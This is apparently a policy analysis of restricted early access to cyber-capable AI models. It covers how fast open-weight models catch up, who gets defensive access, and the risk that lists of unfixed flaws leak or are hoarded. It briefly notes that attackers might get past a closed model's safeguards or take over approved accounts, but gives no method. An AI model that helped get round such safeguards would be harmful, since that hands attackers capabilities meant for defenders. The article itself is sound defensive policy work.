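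AISI cautions that these figures don't predict how soon open models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. At first they seemed far from doing so. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the institute and its American counterpart, found K3 significantly less capable than the newest closed models. Forkast (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models.

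The gap then shrank quickly. These are possible end points for the head start that began when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April:

| Possible end | Months after 7 April | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Release of GLM 5.3, August | 4 to 5 | It came close to Mythos Preview on one test of building exploits |
| Publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, 4 November | 7 | Its strong security score comes from its maker's own test |
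| Usual delay estimated by Lbath and colleagues | 8 | It draws on earlier generations of models |

By early December, the head start that Mythos Preview gave defenders had therefore probably ended or was about to end. Partners had also used the model for several weeks before the announcement, which adds a little to each figure. Newer restricted models, such as GPT-6 Cyber, give approved defenders another lead, but only over attackers who need abilities that the open models lack.

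### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit how much its open release would help attackers, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. On the company's own test of exploiting real flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. K3 had solved 33.3%.

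The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One likely reason is that exploiting software depends largely on understanding code. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's security skills to its general ability in coding and reasoning. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. A developer may be unable to make a good programming model without also making a fairly good hacking model.

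The effect on attackers is probably smaller still. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so an attacker who found K3.1 Pro too weak could use that instead. People who have the weights can also train K3.1 Pro further. Even so, Moonshot gave up some performance to reduce a risk, and the cuts would matter more if other open-weight developers made them too.

### Benchmark scores and real attacks

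After a closed model appears, attacks could take longer to increase than the four-to-seven-month lag on AISI's tests. Nobody defends AISI's simulated networks, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. Criminals also have to choose victims, build reliable tools and find a way to make money. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models had caught up within months at finding and confirming flaws, yet the usual time from disclosure to attack had barely changed.

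The delay could also be shorter than the tests suggest. An attacker might get past a closed model's safeguards or steal an approved user's account, and a government might have a strong model it has kept secret. None of them would have to wait for an open model to be released. Many attacks don't need a frontier model either. The PaperCut attacker used an open-weight model, because the flaws were already public.

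Price also complicates the comparison. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. AISI's comparison doesn't account for this advantage because it gives both models the same number of attempts or the same amount of text to work with. Repeated runs help only if the weaker model sometimes succeeds, and V4-Pro did much worse than Opus on the long test.

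The measured lag is most useful to defenders as a deadline, because it gives a rough date by which attackers could have the ability, whether or not they use it immediately.

### Defenders without early access

By June, about 200 organisations had access through Glasswing. That was at most one in a thousand of the "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" that Anthropic expected would need the most advanced tools.

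The exposed-time formula shows when giving some defenders early access hurts those left out. Suppose that attackers get a comparable open model seven months after the developer finishes its model, unless the developer releases that model to everyone at once. A large software maker takes three months to repair a flaw, and a small project takes six. Each finds its flaw as soon as it has access to the model. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is this reference's own.

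| Policy | Large maker's exposure | Small project's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model at once | 3 months | 6 months |
| Large maker first, small project after 12 months | none | 11 months |
| Large maker first, small project after 6 months | none | 5 months |
| Large maker first, small project after 1 month | none | none |

The top row shows the case for restricting access. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers can use it while even the quickest defenders are still writing patches. But the small project is worst off in the second row, because attackers get a comparable model five months before it does. Restriction helps the project only if it gets access before attackers have a comparable model, however long its repairs take.

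Anthropic's timetable looks most like the third row. Individuals could apply for Mythos models six months after the launch, and K3.1 Pro's weights appeared a month later. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because open-source maintainers could ask for access starting in April, and Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 projects for flaws. A small project may therefore have received a list of its flaws without using the model, in which case its problem would have been finding people to fix them.

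Hospitals and water utilities mostly run software that other companies wrote. They seldom have its source code and usually can't change it, so their suppliers' access to the strongest models matters more than their own. Somebody also has to install the resulting patches. Glasswing's June expansion took this into account by including many vendors, but it would still miss a small company that makes the records system for a few dozen clinics.

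Such a company can now apply for Defense Access, but it has to meet Anthropic's security conditions. From 15 December these include logins that resist phishing and a ban on long-lasting access keys. Anthropic has good reason to require them, since a thief who takes over an approved account can use the model's abilities. The conditions will also shut out some organisations that need help because their security is weak.

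When a Glasswing partner repairs shared software such as Linux or a web browser, countries without a partner of their own can use the patch too. Glasswing helps them much less with software that only they use, such as a national tax system. Anthropic says it intends to extend the programme much further abroad. But when it launched Glasswing, it also wrote that the arrival of such hacking abilities was another reason for the US and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. Governments outside that group may therefore not expect to be among the first to get access.

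### Who decides

The companies that make the models decide who gets protection first, and they also sell access. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that security vendors were rushing to build the new models into their products. A vendor with early access can find flaws that its competitors can't, so choosing which defenders go first also gives some security vendors an advantage. Axios notes that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI limit misuse while still making money from the models.

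This doesn't show that either company chose badly. Glasswing's first partners make software that billions of people use, and an independent panel might well have picked most of them. The danger is greater for applicants whose importance is less obvious, or who compete with the developer or its partners. Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants from each kind of applicant, which makes its decisions easier to predict, but it still decides whether a customer has broken its rules and should lose access.

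Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large projects of this kind. Such a body could publish its reasons and hear appeals, but it would probably be slower. If the head start is only about six months, taking two months to set up a committee would use a third of it. As a compromise, the companies could make urgent decisions and an outside body could review them afterwards.

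The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argues that open-source maintainers need free access, or the best tools will go only to organisations with "the cash and the headcount". The foundation is a Glasswing partner and received some of Anthropic's donations, so it benefits from the programme it praises. Its argument about price is still sound, because a volunteer who earns nothing from a library has little reason to pay for auditing it.

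### Unfixed flaws as a target

Early access produces lists of unrepaired flaws, and anyone who stole such a list would get the results of an expensive search for free. This has happened on a smaller scale. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had broken into a privileged account on its bug-tracking system and read information on 53 severe Firefox flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of them when the intruder saw them, but it believed the intruder had used one of the other ten to attack Firefox users.

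Anthropic's list is far longer, with about 32,900 candidate flaws still unreported on 2 November. Not all of them are real, but Anthropic acknowledges on its dashboard that it has lacked the capacity to report many confirmed flaws. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers after that review. Some of the rest may have reached maintainers directly or turned out to be known already.

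The fingerprints in Anthropic's public ledger don't reveal the details of the flaws. A leak is more likely to come from the places that hold those details, which include Anthropic, six outside firms, the inboxes of 680 projects and the partners' own records. A stolen list would be most valuable to attackers during the period when early access is supposed to protect people, because they don't yet have a comparable model to run the search themselves.

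The risk depends on how long findings wait to be handled, so a developer could reduce it by searching no faster than maintainers and reviewers can keep up. Searching more slowly would leave more flaws undiscovered when the head start ended, but a project that can repair only ten flaws a month gets little more protection from a list of 500 than from a list of the worst 50.

Governments may also want to keep some flaws secret so they can use them to spy. The US has a formal process for deciding whether its agencies should disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret for years and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. It warned Microsoft after learning that others might have the exploit, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt about a third of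 England's NHS trusts, the bodies that run its public hospitals. The patch had been available for two months, so the damage came from slow patching as well as the NSA's secrecy.

Early access could make hoarding flaws more tempting. If only a restricted model can find a certain flaw, an agency with that model may expect that no one else will find it for several months. A different arrangement in China carries a similar risk. Since 2021, makers of network products there have had to report flaws to the government within 48 hours of learning about them, which can be well before a patch exists.

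Gold Eagle raises the same concern, because the NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, one of the programme's participants. There is no public evidence that any government has kept a flaw found through Glasswing or a similar programme, but outsiders probably wouldn't find out if one had. A binding rule requiring Gold Eagle to pass every report to the software's maker would help, and Congress could appoint an inspector to check that it does.

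### Other ways to use the head start

Broader vetted access would help many of the defenders left out of the first programmes, but vetting is more likely to fail at least once as the numbers grow. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance a year of letting an attacker use its account. The chance of at least one such case in a year is about 18% with 200 organisations and over 99% with 5,000. A programme for hundreds of thousands of users must therefore assume that attackers will get into some accounts, and limit the harm they can do with each one.

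Anthropic's access tiers try to give defenders a head start by keeping exploit development out of the most widely available tier. Anthropic can also detect misuse and close the account, which it couldn't do if it had published the model's weights. Misuse of one account is therefore harmful, but it doesn't end the head start for all defenders.

A service that gives people a model's results without direct access to the model could reach more of them, provided it checks who owns the code. A list of flaws in a company's private software is useful mainly to that company. But anyone can download open-source code, so a service that scanned it for any customer would sometimes find flaws for attackers. Sending the results only to the project's maintainers, as OSS Scanner does, avoids most of this problem.

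Paid audits would suit software whose owners can't use a model or keep up with its reports. A government or foundation could pay a team with model access to search the code, confirm the flaws, write the patches and help users install them. The model time may cost less than the human work. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000. If the human work cost another $80,000 per project, which is only an assumption, $100 million would pay for 1,000 projects. Anthropic promised Glasswing $100 million in model credits alone. Old or abandoned software could cost far more to audit.

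The money would do the most good for widely used software that is slow to get fixed and has no rich owner, such as the networking code inside medical devices. OSS Scanner doesn't meet this need because it suits projects that already keep up with the reports they receive.

The remaining option is to delay general release until defenders have finished their repairs. This would fit the policy's purpose, and software owners would have a strong argument for more time. But some repairs take years, and by November maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A developer that waited for 90% to be patched would still be waiting after open-weight models had caught up. It would then be withholding its model from small defenders while attackers used an open-weight one, as in the second row of the exposure table.

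Announcing a release date in advance would be more practical. An AI developer could give all software owners 90 days' notice, as in coordinated disclosure, before releasing a model with a new level of auditing ability. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 63 days after announcing Glasswing, although with high-risk security requests blocked. A hospital supplier could then schedule staff and shutdowns around the date, and the developer could give the earliest access to those whose repairs would take longest. The date would not bind rival developers, so suppliers would still need a plan in case a comparable open-weight model came out first.
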